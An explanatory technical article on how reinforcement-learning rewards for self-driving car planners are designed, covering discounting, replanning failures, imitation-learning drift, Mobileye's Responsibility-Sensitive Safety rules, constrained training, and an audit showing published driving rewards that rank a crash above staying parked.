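# Reinforcement learning for the planner of a self-driving car: how its outputs are rewarded and where the rewards miss unsafe driving

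## What the planner does and what it means to reward its outputs

The planner of a self-driving car decides the car's next motion from a description of the scene and a route. Engineers can write a planner as a set of rules, train it to reproduce recorded human driving (imitation learning), or train it with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the planner tries out motions, usually in a simulator, and a formula turns the result into a number called the reward. Training makes motions with high rewards more likely, so the planner gets better at whatever the formula measures. Whether that makes it drive safely depends on what the designers put into the formula and which part of the planner's output they reward.

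### From sensor data to steering

A conventional self-driving system works in stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) into a list of objects, lanes and signals. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The planner uses that forecast to choose the car's own motion, and a controller translates the choice into steering, throttle and braking. *CarPlanner*, by Zhang, Liang and colleagues, describes a planner for this kind of system. It receives processed data instead of images. Lanes arrive as strings of points with a speed limit at each, crosswalks and stop lines as polygons, and every road user as a series of recent positions with a heading, a velocity and a bounding box.

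The planner's output can be a control command, such as a steering angle and an acceleration for the next instant, or a plan, meaning a path with timing for the next several seconds. Both options appear in *CLEAR* (2026), which fine-tunes a camera-based driving model in the CARLA simulator. A model that issues commands drives the simulated car directly, while one that issues waypoints (points for the car to pass through) needs a fixed controller to convert them into commands. In trial-and-error learning, random variations in steering that are redrawn many times a second mostly cancel out, so the car seldom tries a whole manoeuvre. Varying a plan does produce whole manoeuvres, but Zhang and colleagues note that committing to a longer stretch of the plan makes the car less reactive and leaves fewer decisions per drive to learn from.

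In practice, the car usually follows a plan only briefly before a new one replaces it, which is called replanning. nuPlan, a widely used simulator, takes the starting points of its scenes from about 1,500 hours of recorded human driving. Each scene runs for 15 seconds, and the planner makes a new plan ten times a second. One scene therefore contains about 150 plans, and the car drives only the first tenth of a second of each.

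Many recent systems combine perception and planning in a single network. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these end-to-end models, which take in camera images, navigation commands and the car's own state and produce a future path. The distinction between perception and planner still applies inside such a network, because designers can train the layers that encode the images separately from the layers that produce the path.

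### State, reward, return and advantage

Reinforcement learning treats driving as a sequence of steps. At step *t* the planner receives a state, *s*, and puts out an action, *a*. The action can be a control command or a complete plan, as *Sequence of Expert* (2025) makes explicit in its definition. Zhang and colleagues cut it differently again: their action is the car's next position and heading, and a string of such actions makes up one plan. The policy, written π(*a* | *s*), is the trained mapping from states to actions, and during training it gives a probability to each possible action, so that the car tries different ones. The reward *r* is the number that training assigns to a step. The return adds up the rewards from a given step onwards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

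$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

A return is hard to interpret alone. Minus two may be a triumph in a state where most actions end in a crash. Training therefore uses the advantage, *A*, which measures how much better an action turned out than the average alternative in the same state. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual formula for the update:

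$$\hat g = \text{average over } t \text{ of } \left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; \hat A_t \right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the term with ∇ is the direction in which to shift them to make the chosen action more probable. Multiplying by the advantage sets the sign and size of the shift. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and one near zero barely changes its probability. A near miss or a collision affects the weights only through the advantage.

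The common way to judge an action is to train a second network to predict the return from each state, called the value, *V*. If an action earns *r* and leads to a new state, then *r* + γ*V*(new state) − *V*(old state) is positive when the step went better than expected and negative when it went worse. GRPO, a method popular for language models, doesn't use a second network. It samples several outputs for the same situation and compares each one's reward with the group average.

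With the plain formula, several updates on the same batch of experience can change the policy so much that its performance collapses. Schulman and colleagues designed proximal policy optimization (PPO) to prevent this. PPO takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes any gain from pushing the ratio outside a band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with this band averaged 0.82. The version without any limit averaged −0.39, largely because it did very badly on one task. PPO makes updates steadier but does not correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

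One part of Zhang and colleagues' reward gives −1 to any planned position that collides or leaves the drivable area, and 0 otherwise. With this part alone, the planner mostly stayed where it was, because a car that starts out safe can only lose reward by moving. Its progress score was 33 out of 100 and its overall nuPlan score was 32. Adding a second part, which penalises distance from where the human driver went, raised the overall score to 94. The distance penalty alone scored 90, with more collisions than the combination, so adding the safety term did help.

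### One pedestrian crossing, scored three ways

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second (36 km/h), 47.5 metres from a pedestrian who has just stepped onto a crossing. The planner acts ten times a second, and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared at most. The car holds its speed for four seconds and then brakes fully. It needs 10 metres to stop but has only 7.5, so it hits the pedestrian at 5 metres a second, five seconds after the start. To stop in time, it had to begin braking fully by 3.75 seconds, or gently, at half that rate, by 2.75 seconds. The reward is 0.1 for each metre driven and −10 for hitting someone.

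Suppose first that training scores each action. The forty actions that held the speed earn 0.1 each. The ten braking actions earn less because the car covers less ground, and the last of them also receives the −10 penalty. The actions that caused the collision therefore earn more than those that came too late to prevent it. The return is meant to correct this by counting the penalty against earlier actions too, but the discount factor determines how much of it reaches them. At ten steps a second, a penalty five seconds away is discounted over fifty steps, which multiplies it by about 0.61 if the discount factor is 0.99 and by about 0.005 if it is 0.9.

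| Share of the collision penalty that reaches an action | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 5 s before impact | 61% | 0.5% |
| At the last chance for a gentle stop, 2.25 s before | 80% | 9% |
| At the last chance for full braking, 1.25 s before | 88% | 27% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the first action has a return of about −2.3; with 0.9, its return is about +0.9 for the same drive and collision. The rows below the first action's matter more, since the car doesn't need to brake at the very start. With 0.9, the penalty weighs about three times as much at the last possible moment to brake as it does when the car could still stop gently, which favours late, hard braking. With 0.99, the two weights are nearly equal. But with a high factor, each action's return also includes many later events that the action did not influence, so training needs more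 drives to average them out.

Zhang and colleagues used a much lower discount factor, 0.1, so a collision three positions later in the plan counts only a thousandth as much. Their planner still drives well, probably because the distance penalty applies immediately at every position, so there is little to gain from looking ahead. A reward based only on rare events would be unlikely to work with such a low factor.

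Scoring each action separately can in principle locate the mistake. If the car usually brakes in time, the value network's estimate stays high until about 3.7 seconds, then drops at the action that misses the last chance to brake in time. Working out which earlier action caused a later outcome is called credit assignment. Its accuracy depends on the value network, which needs training on enough late approaches for its estimate to drop when it is too late to brake.

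Training can instead score complete plans. NAVSIM, a benchmark whose driving score later became a popular reward for whole plans, rates four seconds of planned motion. At the start of the approach, a four-second plan to hold speed covers 40 metres and ends 7.5 metres short of the pedestrian. It contains no collision and makes full progress, so only a term that looks beyond the end of the plan, such as time to collision, could lower its score. A second later, a new plan to hold speed includes hitting the pedestrian, and the score falls well before anyone is in danger. Scoring plans is attractive because it gives this early warning. But the plan receives a single score, which does not show that its first second is harmless and the collision comes in its fourth.

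Rewarding plans individually can also miss unsafe driving caused by replanning. Suppose that each plan made in the first 3.5 seconds holds the speed briefly, then brakes just in time to stop before the crossing, and so earns a good score. The car drives only the first tenth of a second of each plan, while it is still holding its speed, so each new plan postpones the braking. By 3.8 seconds, no plan can stop the car. About 35 well-scored plans have led to a collision that scoring each plan separately could not detect, because the fault lies in how the plans followed one another. From then on, comparing candidate plans does not help either. As Yang and colleagues point out, when all candidates in a group score alike, the advantages shrink and the update carries little information.

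Scoring the executed drive closes that gap. The whole approach gets one number, 4.75 for the distance minus 10 for the collision, or −5.25. This score reflects what happened, including replanning, any controller error and, if the simulated pedestrian can react, the pedestrian's reaction. But all fifty steps get the same −5.25, including their fifty good steering outputs. Training can separate the effect of the steering from that of the braking only by comparing many drives in which the braking differed and the steering did not. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the single number for a whole drive with feedback around key moments such as yielding, braking and near collisions. A person or a formula must then pick out those moments.

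Judging a planner's output takes more than calculating a score, as a simulated scene from Zhang and colleagues shows. The car has to turn right and waits for pedestrians to cross. At ten seconds, one of them unexpectedly turns back to cross again. A rule-based planner called PDM-Closed makes an emergency stop, and an imitation-trained version of CarPlanner brakes but stays close to the pedestrian. Both score about 47. The version trained by reinforcement learning has already set off by the ninth second, avoids the encounter and scores 95. The pedestrian's movements came from a recording and would have been the same whatever the car did, so one run is not enough to tell whether setting off early was a good decision or a lucky one.

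In that scene, all three planners scored 100 for avoiding collisions, although Zhang and colleagues write that PDM-Closed "still intersects with this pedestrian". *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that nuPlan counts only collisions classed as the car's fault, which is probably why PDM-Closed kept its full score. The planners differed in their scores for time to collision (0, 0 and 100) and progress. A reward based only on the collision score would have been the same for all three drives.

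### Training the planner without perception

Reinforcement learning needs many trial steps, and generating realistic camera images for each one takes a lot of computation. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of training methods in which the car's outputs affect what it encounters next, identifies the computation needed for rendering and the gap between simulated and real images as the main complications for systems that turn sensor data directly into actions. Most developers therefore avoid generating images at this stage. Some freeze the perception weights and train only the planner. Others use privileged planning, in which the planner trains on the simulator's exact description of the scene. *DriveZero* (2026) takes the second approach. Its action model learns by reinforcement learning from compact scene data, its perception model learns separately from images, and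 a camera-only planner then learns from the drives that the action model produced.

Whether the planner trains with frozen perception or exact scene data, the reward can change how the car responds to an object but not whether perception detects it. If perception misses a pedestrian at a crossing, the planner receives a state with an empty crossing, and holding speed is a reasonable response to that state. With frozen perception, the planner can learn a crude remedy, such as slowing down at every crossing, because misses occur during training and reduce its reward. With exact scene data, no misses occur during training, so the reward doesn't teach the planner to compensate for them.

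*A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026) isolates the effect in an experiment outside driving, where a program plans how to stack blocks from images, some of them blurred. When perception was frozen, any mistake about which block lay on which entered the plan as fact, and planning could not correct it. When the planning objective could also adjust the perception weights, it corrected only some of these mistakes. Stacking blocks is far simpler than driving in traffic, but the mechanism is the same.

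Exact input can also produce driving that works only when the input is exact. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied this in the CARLA simulator, where researchers commonly train a student with cameras and lidar to copy an expert driver with full access to the simulator. The standard expert braked for road users that the car's sensors could not have detected, so a student copying it sees braking without a visible cause. The expert also knew every speed and acceleration exactly, which let it pass others with minimal margins, and a student copying it drives just as tightly on much poorer information. Nguyen and colleagues restricted the expert to what the sensors could detect, slowed it down at night and in heavy rain, and made it keep more distance from oncoming traffic at junctions. The expert's score stayed about the same, while the student's rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100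 on routes of about two kilometres, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 metres.

The expert followed hand-written rules, so the result is evidence about exact input and does not test reinforcement learning. There is little reason to expect a learned planner to drive more cautiously. If training never penalizes tight margins and a progress term rewards them, the planner will drive with them.

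"Exact" also has limits when the scene comes from recordings, because a recording contains only what the recording car could see. Canevaro and colleagues warn that a planner that leaves the recorded path may enter areas that were hidden from that car. If a pedestrian was standing there, the simulator doesn't include them, and the planner is rewarded for driving through the spot.

### Imitation learning, and why its errors compound

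With imitation learning, developers don't have to decide what to reward. They train the planner on recordings of how human drivers responded to different situations, so that its outputs match the human responses as closely as possible. Most planners are trained this way first, and some developers then refine them with reinforcement learning.

Recordings of good human drivers seldom show a car out of position, so a planner trained to copy them has few examples of how to recover. Suppose it copies them almost perfectly but points the car one degree too far to the right. At 10 metres a second, the car drifts 17 centimetres sideways each second. In a comparison with recordings the error stays tiny, because every new test moment places the car back where the human driver had it, in the middle of the lane. On the road the drift adds up, and after about five seconds a car of ordinary width has a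 wheel on the line of an ordinary lane. The recordings contain few such positions, so the planner's next outputs are likely to be worse and to lead to stranger positions still. Low error on recorded data is therefore "necessary but not sufficient", in the words of *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026). Canevaro and colleagues trace the problem to Dean Pomerleau's neural-network driving system ALVINN of 1988, and its formal treatment to a 2011 paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell.

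This example includes both an open-loop test, which scores a plan against a recording without feeding the car's own motion back to the planner, and a closed-loop test, which executes the planner's outputs so that each one changes the situation it faces next. A closed-loop test doesn't have to simulate how other road users react. In nuPlan's non-reactive mode, the car's own movement affects what the planner faces next, which makes the test closed-loop, but everyone else follows the recording and would drive through a car that stopped unexpectedly. NAVSIM simulates a single plan for a few seconds and never returns the result to the planner, so Yang and colleagues class its original version as open-loop, even though its measurements come from simulation.

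Canevaro and colleagues measured how much drift costs. They ran five planners in nuPlan's non-reactive mode and disturbed the steering and acceleration commands, once with random jolts that were independent from step to step and once with disturbances that persisted for about half a second, as a crosswind might. These are the scores out of 100 at the strongest setting:

| Planner | How its developers made it | Undisturbed | Independent jolts | Persistent disturbance |
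|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | imitation | 84 | 52 | 43 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 90 | 63 | 53 |
| PLUTO | imitation plus rules | 93 | 68 | 63 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 93 | 76 | 70 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 94 | 88 | 87 |

Four of the five planners score within about four points of one another when nothing disturbs them. Under persistent disturbance, the two pure imitation planners lose around 40 points each and CaRL loses seven, although the imitation planners had been trained to recover using artificially perturbed recordings. In one run, the Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic.

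Reinforcement learning may not explain all of this. CaRL is a single planner, and its reward closely resembles the measures that nuPlan uses to score it. Canevaro and colleagues leave open how much is due to the reward, to closed-loop training and to the flexibility of the policy. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by training the same planner design with imitation and with reinforcement learning. In undisturbed, non-reactive scenes, the best imitation version scored 93.4 and the best reinforcement learning version 94.1, a very small difference. When the other vehicles reacted, the reinforcement learning version scored 91.1, slightly behind the rule-based PDM-Closed at 91.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to having trained their planner only among vehicles that did not react to it.

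## Mobileye's 2016 proposal: learned decisions inside fixed safety limits

Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, and crashes are so rare that they barely affect that average. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) made an early argument that this is a reason not to rely on the reward for safety. The three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, and wanted to use reinforcement learning for negotiating with other drivers, for instance when merging in dense traffic. They proposed that a trained policy decide what the car tries to do, while a hand-written planner works out the path under certain safety rules that it may never break.

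### The arithmetic of a rare crash

An episode could be one overtaking manoeuvre. If the car doesn't crash, the return *R* is between −1 and 1, depending on whether it gets past smoothly. If it crashes, the return is −*r*. When a crash has probability *p*, crashes contribute −*p* × *r* to the average return.

With *p* at one in a million and *r* at 100, the expected crash penalty, *p* × *r*, is 0.0001. A reckless policy with this crash probability that completes one more overtake in every 10,000 gains 0.0002, so it scores higher than a policy that never crashes. For the crash penalty to matter, *p* × *r* must be at least comparable to the ordinary rewards, so *r* must be at least of order 1/*p*.

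A penalty of that size makes the return extremely noisy. The variance of the return is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Crash episodes alone contribute *pr*² to the average of the square. The average return itself lies within 1 − *p* of −*pr*, so its square is at most (*pr* + 1 − *p*)². Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \;\ge\; p r^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \;\approx\; p r^2 \quad \text{for small } p \text{ and } r \ge 1/p$$

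With *p* at one in a million and *r* at one million, the variance is about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000. The error of an average over *n* episodes is about 1,000/√*n*, so estimating the mean return to within 1 takes about a million episodes. That error is as large as the effect of crashes, which lower the mean by exactly 1. A million episodes contain one crash on average, but there is a 37% chance of none, which makes the policy look perfectly safe, and a 26% chance of two or more, which makes it look at least twice as dangerous as it is. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 100 million episodes.

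A larger crash penalty does not help, because it increases the noise along with the effect of crashes on the mean return. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, any method that learns from the average return needs about 1/*p* episodes before the first crash occurs. Subtracting a baseline from the return, the usual way to reduce noise, only moves the noise into the estimate of the baseline. When a crash does occur, it multiplies that episode's update by minus one million, giving it as much weight as a million ordinary episodes combined.

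PPO, published a year later, would restrain such an update, but it can't provide examples of crashes that haven't occurred in training. Reducing the noise can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose that seven of eight plans score 0.8 and the eighth collides and scores 0. The eighth plan's advantage after the division is −2.6. It would also be −2.6 if that plan were only a little uncomfortable and scored 0.78. *Plan-R1* (2025) derives a general tendency for the division to give too little weight to groups with unsafe plans, because rewards in those groups vary more.

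The number of episodes is a smaller obstacle now than it was in 2016. An episode in the Mobileye experiment lasted about 25 seconds, so a million episodes add up to 290 days of driving. The simulator behind *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) produces 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, enough for a million such episodes in about a minute. At one crash per billion episodes, the same estimate would take 19 hours and would cover only one version of the policy, which keeps changing during training. Developers can also simulate dangerous scenes more often than they occur on the road.

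A fast simulator can still give the wrong crash rate. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a simulator can predict the crash rate of one policy accurately and still be wrong about the next, because the new policy may do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way nobody modelled.

The derivation also assumes that the reward penalizes only crashes, not the danger leading up to them. A reward that falls as the car gets into risky situations gives a signal in many more episodes. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) uses such a reward at every step and reports safe policies even with a crash penalty of zero. This is good evidence that a planner can learn caution without a huge penalty. But safety then depends on whether the reward falls in every dangerous situation, and confirming a crash rate of one in a million by test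 drives would still take millions of episodes.

### Learned goals, fixed planner

In the 2016 design, the policy outputs a set of goals that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call Desires. These are a target speed, a position across the road (the centre of a lane or the line between two lanes), and a label for each nearby vehicle: give way, go ahead, or keep away. A fixed planner translates the goals into penalties. For example, a "give way" label adds no penalty if the car reaches the point where the two paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle. If the car gets there sooner, the penalty increases the earlier it arrives. The planner then searches for the plan with the lowest total penalty over the next second, in steps of a tenth of a second.

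The search is subject to hard constraints. Every point of the plan must lie on the roadway and away from the predicted positions of other vehicles at about that time. If the policy's decision is to go ahead of a car but the gap is too small, the planner must choose the best-scoring plan that the constraints allow.

If breaking these rules only incurs a penalty, a policy can still learn to break them when doing so increases its total reward. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) gives an example from a driving simulator, in which the car learns to drive off the road instead of learning to avoid collisions when leaving the road carries a smaller penalty than a collision. A hard constraint excludes both options from the search.

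Because the planner handles safety, the reward only has to measure how good the manoeuvre was. For a merge, it measured whether the car succeeded, how smoothly it moved and how little it disturbed other drivers. If all returns stay between −1 and 1, their variance is at most 1, and estimating the mean to within 0.1 takes about 100 episodes instead of 100 million.

Choosing goals also makes credit assignment easier. The test case was a double merge, where vehicles arrive from both sides and some must cross to the other side before the road splits. A 25-second episode contains about 250 decisions, and the outcome of the merge is known only at the end. The Mobileye researchers therefore split the choice into smaller ones: whether to change lane, whether to go or edge towards the line, what speed to aim for, and how to treat each vehicle. They could then judge the treatment of other vehicles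 over two or three seconds, or 20 to 30 steps.

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added a related reason for scoring goals instead of steering commands. Suppose the car is 200 metres from its exit on an empty road and has to change lane. Starting now or a tenth of a second later makes almost no difference to the return, so the advantage of the correct steering command is too small to distinguish from noise. The difference in return between changing lane and staying in lane is much larger.

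The 2016 experiment began with imitation learning, then used reinforcement learning in simulation. Two groups of simulated cars took turns for ten rounds, one group learning while the other served as traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues presented the results as videos. They call the work a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment, because the software and data were proprietary, and they leave comparisons with other methods to future work, so the case for the design's safety rested on their argument for it.

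That argument had a gap, because the plan covered only one second. At 16 metres per second, the speed assumed for the merge, a car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop, but a one-second plan covers only 16 metres. A plan can therefore satisfy every constraint and still leave the car with no permissible plan to follow next.

### A gap that always leaves room to stop

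The 2017 paper closes this gap with rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They formalize a careful driver's duties to others: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if possible without causing another.

The rule about the car in front has the simplest formula. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind accelerates until it has had time to respond and only then brakes. The gap is safe if the two don't touch before both have stopped:

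$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\;\; v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right\}$$

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, *b*_min is the minimum braking it must then apply, and *b*_max is the maximum braking expected of the front car.

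Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b*_min = 4 and *b*_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding, reaches 21 metres a second and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The required gap is 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving at 20 metres a second.

Once the gap falls below this value, the rear car may take up to the response time to react, and must then brake at *b*_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that this braking starts early enough to avoid a collision, and the same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of this for motion along the lane. Because the rule sets the latest moment at which braking must start, it also prevents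 the failure in the pedestrian example, where each new plan delayed braking a little longer.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof holds only if the numbers in the formula are right. In the example, modest changes to them move the required gap a long way:

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 instead of 8 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |
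| The rear car responds after 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 56.5 m |
| The rear car commits to braking at 6 instead of 4 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| The front car is really doing 18 m/s instead of 20 m/s | 45.1 m |

The rear car's designers can't know how hard the front car can brake. If the front car brakes harder than they assumed, the guarantee no longer holds. If they assume that it can stop instantly, their car must treat everything ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". The researchers want regulators to set the assumed values.

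*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends the assumptions by comparison with human drivers, who also expect the car ahead to brake like an ordinary car, not a racing car. That is a fair account of what society can ask of a driver, but it means that the strength of the guarantee is a policy choice and can't be derived mathematically.

Cautious parameter values make the car drive too hesitantly. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls the RSS distances "intentionally conservative" and derives a lower limit from physics alone, assuming instant reactions and full braking. For two cars with the same speed and brakes, a limit of that kind is zero, so all 40 metres in the example protect against slow reactions and unequal braking. In dense traffic, other drivers will tend to move into a gap that long, and the car then has to drop back.

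Some of this caution is avoidable. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the rules to other ways of braking, including braking that builds up gradually, and keeps the formal guarantees. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that counting a swerve as a valid response makes the safety condition much less strict. Both changes still require assumptions about other drivers.

Perception is the harder problem. If the perception system measures the front car's speed as 20 metres a second when it is 18, the planner keeps a gap of 40.4 metres where it needs 45.1. If the system misses the car altogether, the planner keeps no gap. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) mainly objects that the equations need correct measurements, and that allowing for uncertain measurements and varying road conditions makes it hard to keep the car safe and still let it get anywhere. Road conditions, such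 as a sudden patch of ice, can even make a situation unsafe while every vehicle obeys the rules.

Mobileye proposes using three independently built perception systems and relying on the majority's judgment of whether a situation is dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that the majority would be wrong less than once in a billion hours if each system makes a critical mistake of either kind (missing a danger or reporting a false one) at most once in 100,000 hours and the mistakes are independent. Developers could then test each system on about 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion.

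The weak point is the assumption that the systems fail independently. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, and the 2017 reply is that cameras would tend to miss objects while lidar would tend to report false ones. That is plausible, but the smaller dataset, at 100,000 hours, can't confirm it. Two independent systems would fail together about once in ten billion hours, and even if joint failures were a thousand times more common, the dataset would most likely contain none.

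Another limit of RSS is that it guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash, not that it will never be in one. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light. The car may pass at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, the car is not to blame under RSS. A planner could therefore obey RSS perfectly and still hit people whom a more cautious driver would have avoided.

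### Training under constraints in 2025 and 2026

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) divides current methods into soft constraints, which training weighs against efficiency, and hard constraints, which are meant to guarantee safety by construction. The standard soft version gives each step a cost *c* alongside its reward. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) states it as

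$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Designers no longer have to decide how many completed merges a crash is worth. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a version in which training adjusts the penalty to the size of the violation. But the 2016 argument also applies to soft constraints. The limit *d* is on an average, so the policy may still crash occasionally. And if the cost counts only crashes, estimating a rate of one in a million still takes about a million episodes.

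Hard constraints limit unsafe behavior, as long as the rules are right. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small demonstration with an agent that crosses a grid with lava on it. A shield, a filter that blocks actions above a set risk, kept violations to a small number during training. Without it, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout. The software calculated the risk of every action in every state in advance, which is feasible on a grid but not in traffic.

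*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, uses the CARLA driving simulator to test a shield designed to handle delayed observations. It describes this work as the first use of shielding for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators.

A policy trained with a safety filter may never learn to act safely without it. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a drone flies through a maze while a fixed layer corrects its accelerations. With the smallest training set, the drone reached its goal 102 times if the layer was active during training and 60 times if the researchers added it afterwards. With more training, adding it afterwards worked better. The drone avoided the walls in both cases. Even with the full dataset, the layer corrected about two fifths of the policy's outputs, so safety still depended on it.

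Much of the newer work on cars tries to make the limits less rigid. *Brain-SAD* (2026) argues that existing soft and hard constraints permit much the same actions in scenes that call for different degrees of caution, and proposes a constraint that changes with the situation. *DRIVE* (2025) learns limits on acceleration, speed and distance, and a fixed optimizer then enforces the hard ones, including a minimum gap to the car in front. Limits that resemble human driving should make a car less overcautious, but there is no longer a proof that the gap is always long enough to stop.

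Mobileye still trains driving decisions with reinforcement learning. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that the company uses simulations with many road users to teach its system how one car's decision affects the others.

PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, also combines learning with fixed limits. Its planner learns by driving among copies of itself and proposes several complete plans. A fixed layer called Guardrails then rejects any that fail collision checks or other basic constraints. Unlike Mobileye's 2016 planner, which searched for a permissible plan itself, Guardrails can only choose among the plans it receives, so the truck needs a fallback in case they all fail. Waymo also has a separate check on board.

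## An audit of published driving rewards

Mobileye's researchers took safety out of the reward, but many others left it in, usually as a collision penalty next to terms for speed, progress or lane keeping. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) worked out what such terms add up to over a whole drive. They collected 19 papers from 2017 to 2020, made up of all they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from venues that specialize in vehicles. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the researchers behind them for missing details.

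They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a fault, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | What goes wrong | Papers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19, arguably 15 |
| Order of preference | A drive that people consider worse earns more | 7 of 9 |
| Tolerance of risk | Driving pays even at crash rates that people would not accept | 9 of 9 |
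| Loopholes | The trained car earns reward by behaving badly | 1 mild case |
| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something that matters | 10 of 10 |
| Double counting | Two terms charge for the same outcome | no count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the car drove well | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | Readers cannot reconstruct the training problem | 9 of 10 |

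Some totals are below ten because collisions were impossible in one task and only eight groups explained how they had arrived at their reward. Several counts depend on judgment. For example, nobody has settled what a complete driving reward contains, so "missing" means missing from a list that Knox and colleagues drew up.

### A crash, a parked car and a finished drive

People find it hard to give a drive a numerical score but can often say which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues compared three drives: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, one in which the car never leaves its parking space, and one that reaches the destination. Almost anyone would rank arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last. A sound reward should give the three drives returns in the same order.

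The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 does not. It pays 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts up to 2 points for overlapping the pavement, up to 2 for overlapping another lane, and 0.00002 for total damage to the car, if damage runs from 0 to 1 as Knox and colleagues assume. On a one-kilometre route at 60 km/h, the returns are:

- arriving: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003
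- crashing halfway, after swerving fully into another lane: 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501
- staying parked: 0

The crash earns 501 points more than staying parked. Wrecking the car costs as much as falling 0.02 millimetres short on progress.

The same calculation for four of the other papers gives these returns:

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
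| Crossing a junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| City driving in CARLA (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving in CARLA (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

Only the crowd and junction rewards have the right order. The 2018 city reward adds the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second and subtracts 100 for hitting a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the car regains those 100 points in less than two tenths of a second.

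A crash also ends the drive, so the car loses all further reward. This probably explains why cars trained on these rewards learn to avoid collisions at all. With the discount factor of 0.9 used for the 2018 city reward, a car that crashes at 60 km/h loses about 600 in future reward, six times the explicit penalty. But this deterrent is only as large as the remaining reward. Under the 2017 CARLA reward, a car that crashes one metre before its destination finishes with about 1,000 points, 3 fewer than a car that arrives.

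The exact returns depend on assumptions by Knox and colleagues, who left out discounting and had to guess route lengths and speeds for several papers. Other reasonable guesses would be unlikely to change the order, because the gaps between the returns are wide. One of the seven rewards with the wrong order was for a racing game, where crashes cause no injuries.

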